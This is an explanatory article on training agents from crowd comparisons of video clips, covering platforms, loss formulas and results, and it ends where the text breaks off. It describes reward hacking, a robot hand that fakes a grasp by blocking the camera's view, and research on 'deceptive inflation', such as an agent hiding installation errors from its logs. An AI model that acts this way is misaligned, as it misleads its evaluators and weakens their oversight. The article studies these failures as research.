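# Crowdsourced feedback on agent behaviour from video clips and on-screen explanations

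## Agents, rewards and crowd workers

Crowdsourced feedback on agent behaviour is a method of training computer programs in which members of the public watch what a program does and judge it, usually online for a small fee. They need no skill in programming or robotics. In the best-known form, clip comparison, a person watches two short videos of the program at work, such as a simulated robot learning to walk or a character in a video game, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses hundreds or thousands of these picks to learn how to score behaviour, and the program then practises to raise its score.

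The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program is called an agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation. The sequence of situations and actions in one run is called a trajectory. A reward function gives each step a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total. In a video game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward. For a simulated walking robot, a programmer writes a formula based on distances, positions and speeds.

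### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula is easy to write, but training favours whatever behaviour scores well on it, which may be nothing like what the programmer intended.

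Their backflip is a clearer example of a goal that is easier to judge than to program or demonstrate. They wanted the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip backwards and land upright repeatedly. If a programmer rewarded only backward rotation, the robot might earn just as much by toppling over and rolling. If the programmer added rewards for height and for landing on the foot, they would have to decide how much weight to give each. Demonstration is no easier, since a person would have to steer the robot's joints moment by moment. But almost anybody can watch two short videos and say which looks more like a backflip. The Hopper learned its flips from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues made those judgements themselves, so the backflip is good evidence that choices between videos can convey this kind of goal, but it doesn't show how well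 strangers on the internet would convey it.

A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and a clip is a segment rendered as video for a person to watch. In a clip comparison, a person watches two clips and picks one, or says that they are equal or can't be compared. The recorded answer is the label. A reward model is an estimate of the reward function that an algorithm learns from the labels. People don't always pick the segment with the larger partial return (the sum of the rewards within it), so every method also needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function determines the probability that they pick a given clip.

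### Other ways of telling an agent what to do

Clip comparison competes with older kinds of human feedback, and they differ mostly in what they demand of the person.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the agent through it | Enough skill to do the task well |
| Numerical rating | Gives a stretch of behaviour a score | A scale that does not drift between the first score and the last |
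| Live praise or blame | Signals approval or disapproval while the agent practises | Quick judgement, and attention for as long as the agent needs a trainer |
| Clip comparison | Picks the better of two clips | The ability to tell better from worse |

A demonstration is probably the most informative of these, because it gives the agent a correct action at every step. The agent can copy the actions directly, or an algorithm can infer the reward function that would explain them. But Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, that some tasks are too hard for people to perform well and that good demonstrations are expensive to collect.

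People can train an agent through live praise and blame without being skilled at the task themselves. TAMER, a system from 2009, assumes that the trainer has a private reward function that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to any action in any situation. The program learns to predict those values and takes the action with the highest prediction. In tests of a later version, Deep TAMER, the trainers also performed the task, and the agent ended up better at it than they were. This is encouraging for every method that relies on judges, because a judge's own ability at the task does not limit the agent's.

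It is hard to know what a trainer means by "good" in live feedback. COACH, another system in the survey, assumes that trainers praise an action when it improves on the agent's current behaviour, so they praise it less as the agent gets better. TAMER assumes that the same action earns the same praise throughout. The developers of COACH tested several such interpretations with simulated trainers and found that whether learning converges depends critically on whether the real feedback matches the assumed kind. Zhang and colleagues add that the instructions given to trainers can change the kind of feedback they give. Clip comparison has the same problem, since a preference model is also a guess about what people mean by their answers. But people can watch clips whenever they are free, while in some live systems the agent learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. That is a drawback because,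 as Christiano and colleagues note, an agent may need thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game.

Christiano and colleagues say that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent numerical ratings, above all for simulated robots, but they offer this as experience from their project, not as a measured result. They did measure how well the algorithm learned from each kind of feedback, using a synthetic labeller, a program that answers from a known reward function in place of a person. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from ratings on the robot tasks, and neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games. The case against ratings is decent for robots and weaker elsewhere, and the claim about human consistency needs a proper test.

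A strict choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It leaves out which moment decided the choice, why, and how strongly the person preferred one clip. The method therefore needs many labels and makes economic sense only if they are cheap. They were cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels required roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

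### How a crowdsourcing platform works

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors for most of their labelling. Researchers without contractors can use a crowdsourcing platform, a website where people pay others to do small tasks. For two decades the obvious choice was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. According to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), the service closed permanently on 30 September 2026, and requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject pending work.

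Interpreting a study that recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk requires knowing how the platform worked. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe the process from the worker's side. A customer, called the "requester", posted a Human Intelligence Task, a self-contained question with a set payment, which could be a single clip comparison. A worker who met the requester's conditions accepted the task and submitted an answer within a time limit. The requester then had 30 days to approve the answer and pay, or to reject it and pay nothing. Requesters could reject an answer because they believed it was wrong, and the worker's recourse was to write to the requester, who might not reply. Requesters could also reserve tasks for "Master Workers", whom Amazon selected using statistical models based on approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work.

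Mechanical Turk tasks paid a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon's documentation claimed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though that figure is not recent. The article also mentions a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, which found that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. The article lists Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor among the firms that now recruit people for this kind of work.

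Prolific developed around academic research, and its rules differ from Amazon's in ways that affect labels. A researcher posts a study, typically a batch of questions, and chooses who may see it using several hundred filters, such as first language, field of study and approval rate (the share of a participant's past submissions that researchers have accepted). Most of the filters rely on information that participants report about themselves; age and country of residence are the main details that Prolific verifies. Prolific doesn't filter for English fluency by default, so researchers whose instructions are in English have to request it. An algorithm then spreads access among the eligible participants. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* explains that those with access fill the places first come, first served.

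Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. At those rates, the five hours of labelling from 2017 would cost $40 to $60, excluding Prolific's fee and the pay of any second worker who checks the labels. Participants receive a fixed sum however long they take, so a worker who clicks through the clips quickly earns more per hour than one who watches each clip twice. The same was true of Amazon's price per task.

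Researchers can withhold payment for careless answers only on limited grounds. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists skipping crucial questions, failing attention checks, plainly making no effort, failing an authenticity check, and finishing exceptionally fast. Low accuracy on the researcher's own measure is not a valid ground, so the researcher may drop that participant's labels from the analysis but still has to pay for them. This seems fair for clip comparison, where two honest people can disagree, but it makes payment only a weak signal of quality. The speed rule can also be impossible to apply, because "exceptionally fast" means three standard deviations below the mean completion time. If a study takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four, the cutoff is minus two minutes, so nobody can be rejected for speed. If the researcher takes no action for 21 days, all submissions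 are approved by default.

Researchers need not reject a participant who twice fails a fair comprehension check. Prolific lets them ask the participant to return the submission, which reopens the place for someone else. Since spring 2026, the company has also promised researchers double credits for submissions from AI agents. Under the terms in Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the refund covers only submissions flagged by Prolific's own in-study check, and only in studies built in one of four supported survey tools. Researchers therefore get nothing if an AI agent fools the check, and a laboratory that shows its clips on its own web page is not covered. Prolific says the check, which looks at things like mouse movement and pacing, was fully accurate in its own tests.

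### Before 2017

Asking for a choice between two pieces of behaviour predates the deep learning version of the method. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed showing an expert two short runs that start from the same situation and asking which is closer to the behaviour the expert wants. These runs, which would now be called segments, were ten steps long in most of their tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulator with very fine time steps. The three also used a preference model, which measures how far each run strays from what the ideal agent would have done from that starting point, takes the difference between the two distances, and adds random noise before the choice. Under this model, the expert is nearly always right about pairs that differ a lot and close to guessing about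 pairs that look alike.

The "expert" in their experiments was a program that knew the target behaviour, so no person had to compare the runs. The method worked on four standard test problems, and choosing the pairs carefully could save many queries. Starting both runs from the same situation also requires a simulator that can return to any chosen moment. Christiano and colleagues later dropped this requirement, and their clips generally start from different situations. This makes a choice harder to interpret, since one agent may look worse only because its clip began in a worse situation.

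Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked for preferences between whole trajectories. According to Christiano and colleagues, this line of work dealt with small problems and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had picked by hand. The switch from whole trajectories to short clips did much to make the later work practical. That work collected around a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

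In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) used a website of the same name to show non-experts videos, mostly under 15 seconds long, of a robot moving through living rooms and bedrooms with people in them. Viewers marked stretches of a single video as good, bad or neutral instead of comparing videos. A stretch where the robot rolled between someone and the television, for example, was bad. The database held 2,500 trajectories in 122 rooms.

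Viewers never said why a stretch was bad, and a robot crossing a busy room may disturb several people at once. Jain and colleagues therefore treated the reason as a hidden variable. Their algorithm guesses which activity the robot probably disturbed at each point on a bad stretch, adjusts 30 numbers that describe where each activity is sensitive, and guesses again. It learned some believable manners, such as crossing well away from a person watching television. The site also showed a written description of the scene beside the video. This was an early example of what can be called an explanation overlay, meaning text, marks or figures on or next to a clip that explain something the video alone does not make clear. A year later, de la Cruz and colleagues asked the crowd for advice to give game-playing agents.

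Wilson's automated expert had the full record of both runs and an exact criterion for comparing them, while a crowd worker has only a second or two of video and a few lines of instructions. The worker's answer therefore depends heavily on what the clips show and hide, which two clips are paired, and what the worker is asked and told. For example, "Which is better?" and "Which is closer to a backflip?" are different questions, and an overlay may help or mislead. A worker can sometimes also give a rationale, which is a reason for the choice, in words or in marks on the clip. Researchers can assess the answers by checking labels against a known reference such as the task's true reward (label accuracy), showing a worker the same pair twice (self-consistency), or showing the same pair to several workers (inter-worker agreement). High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because workers who misread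 a clip in the same way will agree with each other and still be wrong.

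## How a choice between two clips trains an agent

A label records only which of two clips a person preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every step the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. One, the policy, takes the agent's latest observation and picks an action. They used the labels to train the other, the reward model, which takes an observation and an action and returns a score. They used these scores to train the policy.

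### The training loop

At first the agent acts at random, and people label some of this behaviour before the agent learns anything. These early labels make up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and the first 500 on the Atari games. Without them, the agent would train on arbitrary scores and might permanently pick up a bad habit. Training then repeats five steps.

1. The agent acts in its environment and produces trajectories.
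2. A program cuts segments out of the agent's latest behaviour and pairs them up, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree. A segment lasts 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, on the Atari games.
3. A person watches the two clips side by side and clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell.
4. The program stores the answer with the two segments and refits the reward model to the stored answers.
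5. The agent's learning algorithm treats the reward model's score for each step as the reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more of it.

These steps all happen at the same time. The agent keeps practising while people watch clips, so a slow labeller never holds it up. But the reward model also keeps changing while the agent trains on it, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that were known to cope with a changing reward.

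People see very little of what the agent does. The backflip agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). At 1.5 seconds a clip, the 900 comparisons would have contained about 45 minutes of footage. The reward model has to generalise from those clips to score the rest.

### From a click to a probability

The program stores each answer as a pair of weights, μ₁ and μ₂, that add up to one. If the person prefers clip 1, the weights are 1 and 0, and if they prefer clip 2, the weights are 0 and 1. A tie gives each clip a weight of 0.5. If the person clicks "can't tell", the program discards the comparison. A tie is evidence that the two clips are worth about the same, whereas "can't tell" has no effect on the reward model, though the two answers may feel similar to a worker who can't decide.

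The preference model in this method compares sums of scores. Let R₁ be the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of segment 1, and R₂ the same sum for segment 2. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂, the probability for clip 2, is 1 − P₁. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and here the gap between two sums predicts how often people pick one clip over the other.

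Suppose the predicted sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and P₁ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.731. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because P₁ depends only on the difference between the sums. If the two segments have the same number of steps, adding the same constant to the score of every step changes no prediction, so the labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on them.

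The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the answers:

loss = −Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

where the sum runs over all the stored comparisons. In the example, a click on clip 1 adds 0.31 to the loss and a click on clip 2 adds 1.31. A tie adds 0.81. It would add only 0.69 if the two sums were equal, so a tie pulls the sums together.

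A click on clip 1 raises the score of every step in segment 1 and lowers the score of every step in segment 2, all by the same amount, because the formula uses only the sum of the scores in each segment. A single label therefore doesn't show which moment decided the choice. Over many labels, the changes roughly cancel out for a step that appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips. A step that appears mostly in preferred clips, such as an enemy ship exploding, ends up with a high score.

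A plain sum also gives an event the same weight at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues say one could discount by time instead, and later researchers have proposed replacing the sum with other quantities, such as regret.

### Allowing for mistaken clicks

If one sum exceeds the other by 10, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that a person picks the worse clip. Nobody clicks that reliably. People slip at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers land on each clip, so the prediction becomes

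P₁′ = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.05

In the example, this lowers 0.731 to 0.708. However large the gap, the prediction can't rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05.

The cap matters most when somebody clicks the wrong clip. The table shows the effect of one wrong click at different gaps. "Pull" is how strongly the click draws the two sums together when the algorithm refits the reward model (formally, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap).

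| Gap between the sums | Loss, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers | Pull, plain formula | Pull with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Under the plain formula, the loss from a mistaken click keeps growing with the gap, but with the allowance it never exceeds 3.00 (−ln 0.05). At a gap of 5, balancing one mistaken click takes about 150 correct clicks on the same pair under the plain formula and about 17 with the allowance.

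Because of this protection, a correct label also has little effect when the reward model is confident but badly wrong. The allowance doesn't help with mistakes that many workers share, because it assumes that errors fall evenly on both clips. It also assumes the same 10% for every worker, though some later methods estimate each worker's reliability separately.

### Results on robots and Atari games

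Christiano and colleagues tested the loop mainly on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. They also removed the rule that ends a run when the robot falls over, because the ending itself would reveal that falling is bad.

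The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a task. Unlike anonymous crowd workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, they signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and could message a member of the team if the clips ran out.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a synthetic labeller, and with ordinary training on the true reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The instructions had told people to prefer an Ant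 that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal, so some of the advantage came from the instructions.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the synthetic labels were based only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent got useful feedback earlier. The conference version of the paper adds two other possible explanations: a change in the relative scale of the rewards, or the setting that encourages the agent to explore.

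The results are good evidence that a few hundred human labels can train a simulated robot, but weak evidence about exactly how far people fall short of the perfect synthetic labeller. Each human result on the robots comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five, and an author labelled two of the eight tasks because time was short.

The seven Atari games needed far more labels and gave mixed results. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary training. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent came close to the level of ordinary training but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never reached that level but still improved a lot. The contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games, their labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as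 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the contractors' labels fell short because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling that left some stretches of behaviour with too few labels.

Human labels worked worst on Qbert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking, the agent trained on the contractors' labels beat the one trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anything, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

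People don't always give useful hints, though. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same kind of loop on nine games, with contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. The agents also started from recordings of expert play. Human labels beat synthetic ones only on Beamrider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers told the contractors to judge only the outcomes they saw, but the contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. Two further problems with Montezuma's Revenge were that the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and that the game is very sensitive to labelling errors.

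The behaviour that people reward along the way probably leads to points more reliably in Enduro than in Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro, progress towards passing a car nearly always leads to points.

The backflip was one of a separate group of tests in which no reward function existed and the researchers compared the clips themselves. They also trained the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. The Enduro agent did this for much of the time but had trouble when the background changed. These goals have no score, so the evidence consists of videos. The best available comparison is with a reward function for the backflip that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand. The resulting flip worked but looked less elegant than the one trained with under an hour of choosing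 between clips.

### Why the labels have to keep coming

In tests with a synthetic labeller, Christiano and colleagues got poor results from the simpler approach of collecting all the labels before training the agent. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that if labelling stops early, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations no labeller has judged. The reward model still scores these situations, sometimes too highly. Because the agent is trained to seek high scores, it learns to favour the overrated situations, which researchers call reward hacking.

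A new agent can exploit a frozen reward model even if the model comes from the end of a successful run and its labels cover everything from random to skilled play. Ibarz and colleagues froze such models and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better on any of the nine games than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, as the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed. A new agent doesn't retrace the old one's path, so it can find loopholes that the old one never came across. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When labelling continues, the agent's exploits appear in the clips, people mark them down, and the reward model learns to predict less reward for them the next time it is refitted.

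Labels are still most useful early on, when the agent has the most to learn. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked for them at a rate proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far. The rate halves by frame 2 million and halves again by frame 6 million. On the Atari games, the reward model also trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips of clumsy play don't outweigh the new ones.

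More labels of the old behaviour would not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers commonly train these models on people's choices between two written replies, usually collected in one batch before reinforcement learning starts. No reward model can match people's judgement everywhere, so the best fit is the one that does well on the replies common in that batch. Training then changes which replies are common, so the old fit is no longer the best one, even with unlimited labels.

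Asking people to compare the new replies would fix this, but it takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old labels. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to produce one reply in a pair, and twice as likely to produce the other, the label for that pair counts six times. In their tests on summaries and chatbot replies, this beat standard training and needed no new labels. The method works only if the original model had some chance of producing the new behaviour, which is always true of a language model. It would probably fail for the Hopper, because a robot that moves at random almost never does a backflip, so there would be no old labels worth counting more.

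### The same loop in 2025 and 2026

According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most methods for learning from preferences still follow the 2017 recipe closely and add ways to use fewer labels or improve the agent's training. *PrefO2O* (2026), for example, uses the same choice formula and cross-entropy loss for robot control, and lets the person answer that they have no preference.

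Real robots can't practise for thousands of simulated hours, so researchers run the loop in rounds. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collect preferences, train the robot on all its recorded runs, then record new attempts and collect preferences on those. Their annotators compare whole trajectories on several named qualities, such as speed and care. When a robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator at first judged whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, the annotator turned to wrinkles and alignment, which couldn't be judged at the start because there were no neat folds to compare.

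*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does not use a reward model. Its algorithm collects several judgements of the same pair, calculates the share that favours segment 1, and inverts the choice formula to find the gap. If 73.1% of the judgements favour segment 1, the gap is 1. The algorithm then trains the policy directly on these gaps, with new comparisons in every round. This avoids the errors of a reward model but requires several answers for every pair, which would be very expensive with paid workers.

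The biggest change since 2017 is in who labels the pairs of clips. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text, labels them in place of a person. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from only ten labelled pairs and spread those labels to thousands of others by matching clips that look alike. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, so it avoids the trouble that arose on Pong when the agent moved into new situations.

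Even the ten starting labels come from a script that reads the true reward, which Luu and colleagues describe as common practice. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) also notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses such a script because people cost too much. Scripted labels leave out the effects of people misreading clips or getting bored, so most recent results can't show how well the loop works with labels from a crowd.

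## What a clip shows and what it hides

A person comparing clips can only guess at what the camera misses, whereas a synthetic labeller adds up the true reward in each segment without using the video. The original reward functions for the simulated robots included a penalty for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). Viewers can't see torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties before they ran their tests. This made the tests fairer to human labellers, but it means the good results with 700 labels come from tasks in which a viewer could see nearly everything that counted. The owner of a real robot would also care about worn-out motors, and clip comparisons alone would not convey that concern.

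### Clips against single frames

Christiano and colleagues tested the shortest possible clip, a single frame, on the robot tasks. They used one-step segments instead of the usual 1.5 seconds, with 700 labels from a synthetic labeller and five runs per task. The difference in performance was large, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match the results from longer clips. They did not run the test on the Atari games, where the reward model always takes in several frames at once.

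The advantage probably comes from how much behaviour each label covers, since a 1.5-second segment contains between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the robot. It can't come from people finding moving pictures easier to follow, because no people took part. Human viewers have further reasons to prefer clips. Under the instructions for the Half-Cheetah, for example, the robot should move to the right as fast as possible, and a still picture doesn't show speed. In Atari games, points can be so rare that two single frames would usually tie at zero. Christiano and colleagues note that, because they used clips, ties never made up a large majority of their data.

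Christiano and colleagues also say that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single frames. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Shorter clips would have saved little time, because workers would still have needed to work out what they were seeing. Longer clips would have made each label more useful, but less useful per frame. The rule is sensible, but they give no timings for different lengths, and the right length must vary with the task. At 1.7 seconds, clips of Qbert were probably still too short to follow.

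Unlike a single frame, a longer clip also makes the viewer weigh good moments against bad ones, and in a video of several minutes the viewer has to do this constantly. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a red dot. The instructions told viewers to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout over one that was near for a while and far for a while.

### Making two clips comparable

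The two clips in a pair should normally be the same length, because the choice formula adds up the scores of each clip's steps. Suppose the reward model scores every step 0.1, and the clips have 25 and 50 steps. The sums are 2.5 and 5, so the formula predicts that people will pick the longer clip 92% of the time, even though the behaviour is equally good in both. If every step scored −0.1, the prediction would drop to 8%, so adding a constant to every score can reverse the prediction when the lengths differ. An algorithm could compare averages instead of sums, but it would then rate a second of good work as highly as a minute of it.

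Starting situations are harder to match. In 2017 they generally differed, and the contractors had to ignore how the agent had got there. For instance, having more lives or being on a later level didn't count in an agent's favour. If an agent was already dead when the clip began, the contractors could treat its play as average, but a death during the clip counted against it. Separating skill from circumstances in this way is difficult when one Breakout player has a full wall of blocks to hit and the other has two blocks left.

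Starting both clips from the same situation avoids this difficulty but can make the labels less informative for training. If two 1.5-second clips both begin with the robot on its feet, raters will rarely get to compare standing up with lying on its back, a difference the reward model also has to learn. The clips may also look too alike to judge.

Playback speed matters most when speed is part of the task. If one Half-Cheetah clip ran at double speed, that robot would look better than it was. The Atari clips ran at 15 frames a second. The agent acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so people saw the game at its normal speed. Slow motion might help them catch a quick collision, and fast-forward would save time on long waits, but either could make a movement look more careful or more jerky than it was. Looping a clip gives the viewer a second chance to notice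 something, but it takes more time and adds a misleading jump where the end meets the beginning. These effects are plausible, but Christiano and colleagues report no test of speed or looping.

Showing two clips side by side lets the viewer check one against the other, but the viewer can't look closely at both at once. Showing them in turn lets the viewer give each clip full attention, but then the viewer has to compare them from memory. In either layout, the program should swap the clips' positions at random. Some workers may tend to click left when unsure, and random swapping spreads those mistakes evenly over the better and worse clips. The 10% allowance for random answers is based on the assumption that mistakes are spread this way.

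The camera also has to keep the relevant objects in view. In the Pendulum task, the pendulum often slid off the side of the screen. The instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers, but if the pendulum was visible in only one clip and hadn't fallen, they were to prefer that clip. The agent was therefore rewarded partly for keeping the pendulum on screen.

### The hand in front of the object

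The best-known failure caused by a camera view comes from the same project. OpenAI described it on its website in June 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be grasping it. A flat picture gives few clues to distance, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it.

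OpenAI's researchers solved this problem by drawing thick white lines at fixed places in the scene to help evaluators estimate depth by comparing the hand's position with the lines. The lines are a simple explanation overlay, and an unusually neutral one, because they restore information the camera lost without suggesting which clip is better.

OpenAI says the lines addressed the problem, but it doesn't report how many people were fooled, how many labels were wrong or how much the lines improved the labels. The case is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often. The failure can happen without the agent having any notion of deceiving people. A hand that happened to drift in front of the object got good labels, and training made that movement more common.

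### Why training can favour looking good

The same thing can happen without a robot or a camera. The general argument has four premises:

1. People choose between clips according to what the clips show and what they assume about the rest.
2. The reward model learns to predict these choices, so it learns how good behaviour looks.
3. Training makes behaviour with a high predicted reward more common.
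4. Some behaviour that the agent can discover looks better than the behaviour that is really best.

Training will therefore tend to move the agent from doing the task well to only appearing to. The first three premises more or less describe the method, so the argument depends on the fourth, which holds for some tasks more than others. A robot filmed from the side can hardly fake moving to the right, but a robot hand can easily fake a grasp by hovering, which is easier to discover than grasping.

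Continued labelling corrected most of the reward hacking described earlier, but it doesn't help when an agent exploits a blind spot in the video. The behaviour still looks good in later clips, so people rate it highly again.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this argument into mathematical form. Let G be the true total reward of a trajectory. The viewer can't be sure which trajectory produced the video, so they assign a probability to each possibility. Let G_obs be the average of G weighted by those probabilities, which is how good the trajectory looks to the viewer. Lang and colleagues assume that people choose by the usual formula, but with G_obs in place of G. If each trajectory always produces the same video, then even with unlimited labels the algorithm learns G_obs instead of G, and the agent learns to maximise G_obs.

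A viewer can make two kinds of error about a trajectory:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that looks better than the ideal behaviour and increases the average overestimation. "Overjustification" is behaviour that does worse than the ideal but reduces the average underestimation, usually because the agent gives up some real reward to display its good work. They prove that if no behaviour is both ideal and best-looking, the best-looking behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

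The proof uses the fact that G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻ for every trajectory. The best-looking agent has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the ideal agent, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, its average E⁻ lower, or both.

Suppose a robot hand's real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. One agent grasps the object on half its attempts and visibly misses on the rest. Another always hovers the hand in front of the object, which looks identical to a real grasp. Viewers who see that picture think there is an 80% chance of a grasp.

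| Average over many attempts | Real attempts | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (G) | 0.5 | 0 |
| How good it looks (G_obs) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Overestimation (E⁺) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Underestimation (E⁻) | 0.1 | 0 |

Hovering looks twice as good as a real attempt, even though it achieves nothing. More suspicious workers would still rank it higher, because they would doubt real grasps just as much. If they thought there was only a 10% chance that an apparent grasp was real, real attempts would look worth 0.05 and hovering 0.1. A general warning not to trust appearances therefore wouldn't help workers, who need a way to tell a grasp from a hovering hand.

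Lang and colleagues give two examples about installing software. In one, the person sees only a log, and the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the person would rather not read. A person who is too suspicious when there is no message trains the agent to produce the log anyway, which is overjustification.

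Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a synthetic labeller that had the assumed beliefs. The agent changed its behaviour at the point the theory predicted in every case for hidden errors and in all but four cases for long logs. These are tiny problems without human participants, so the results confirm little beyond the mathematics. The paper also cites two 2024 studies as detailed evidence that similar behaviour emerges when evaluators have limited information or time. Its analysis also covers an important family of methods that train directly on people's choices, without a reward model, so those methods don't avoid the problem.

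### When another view solves the problem

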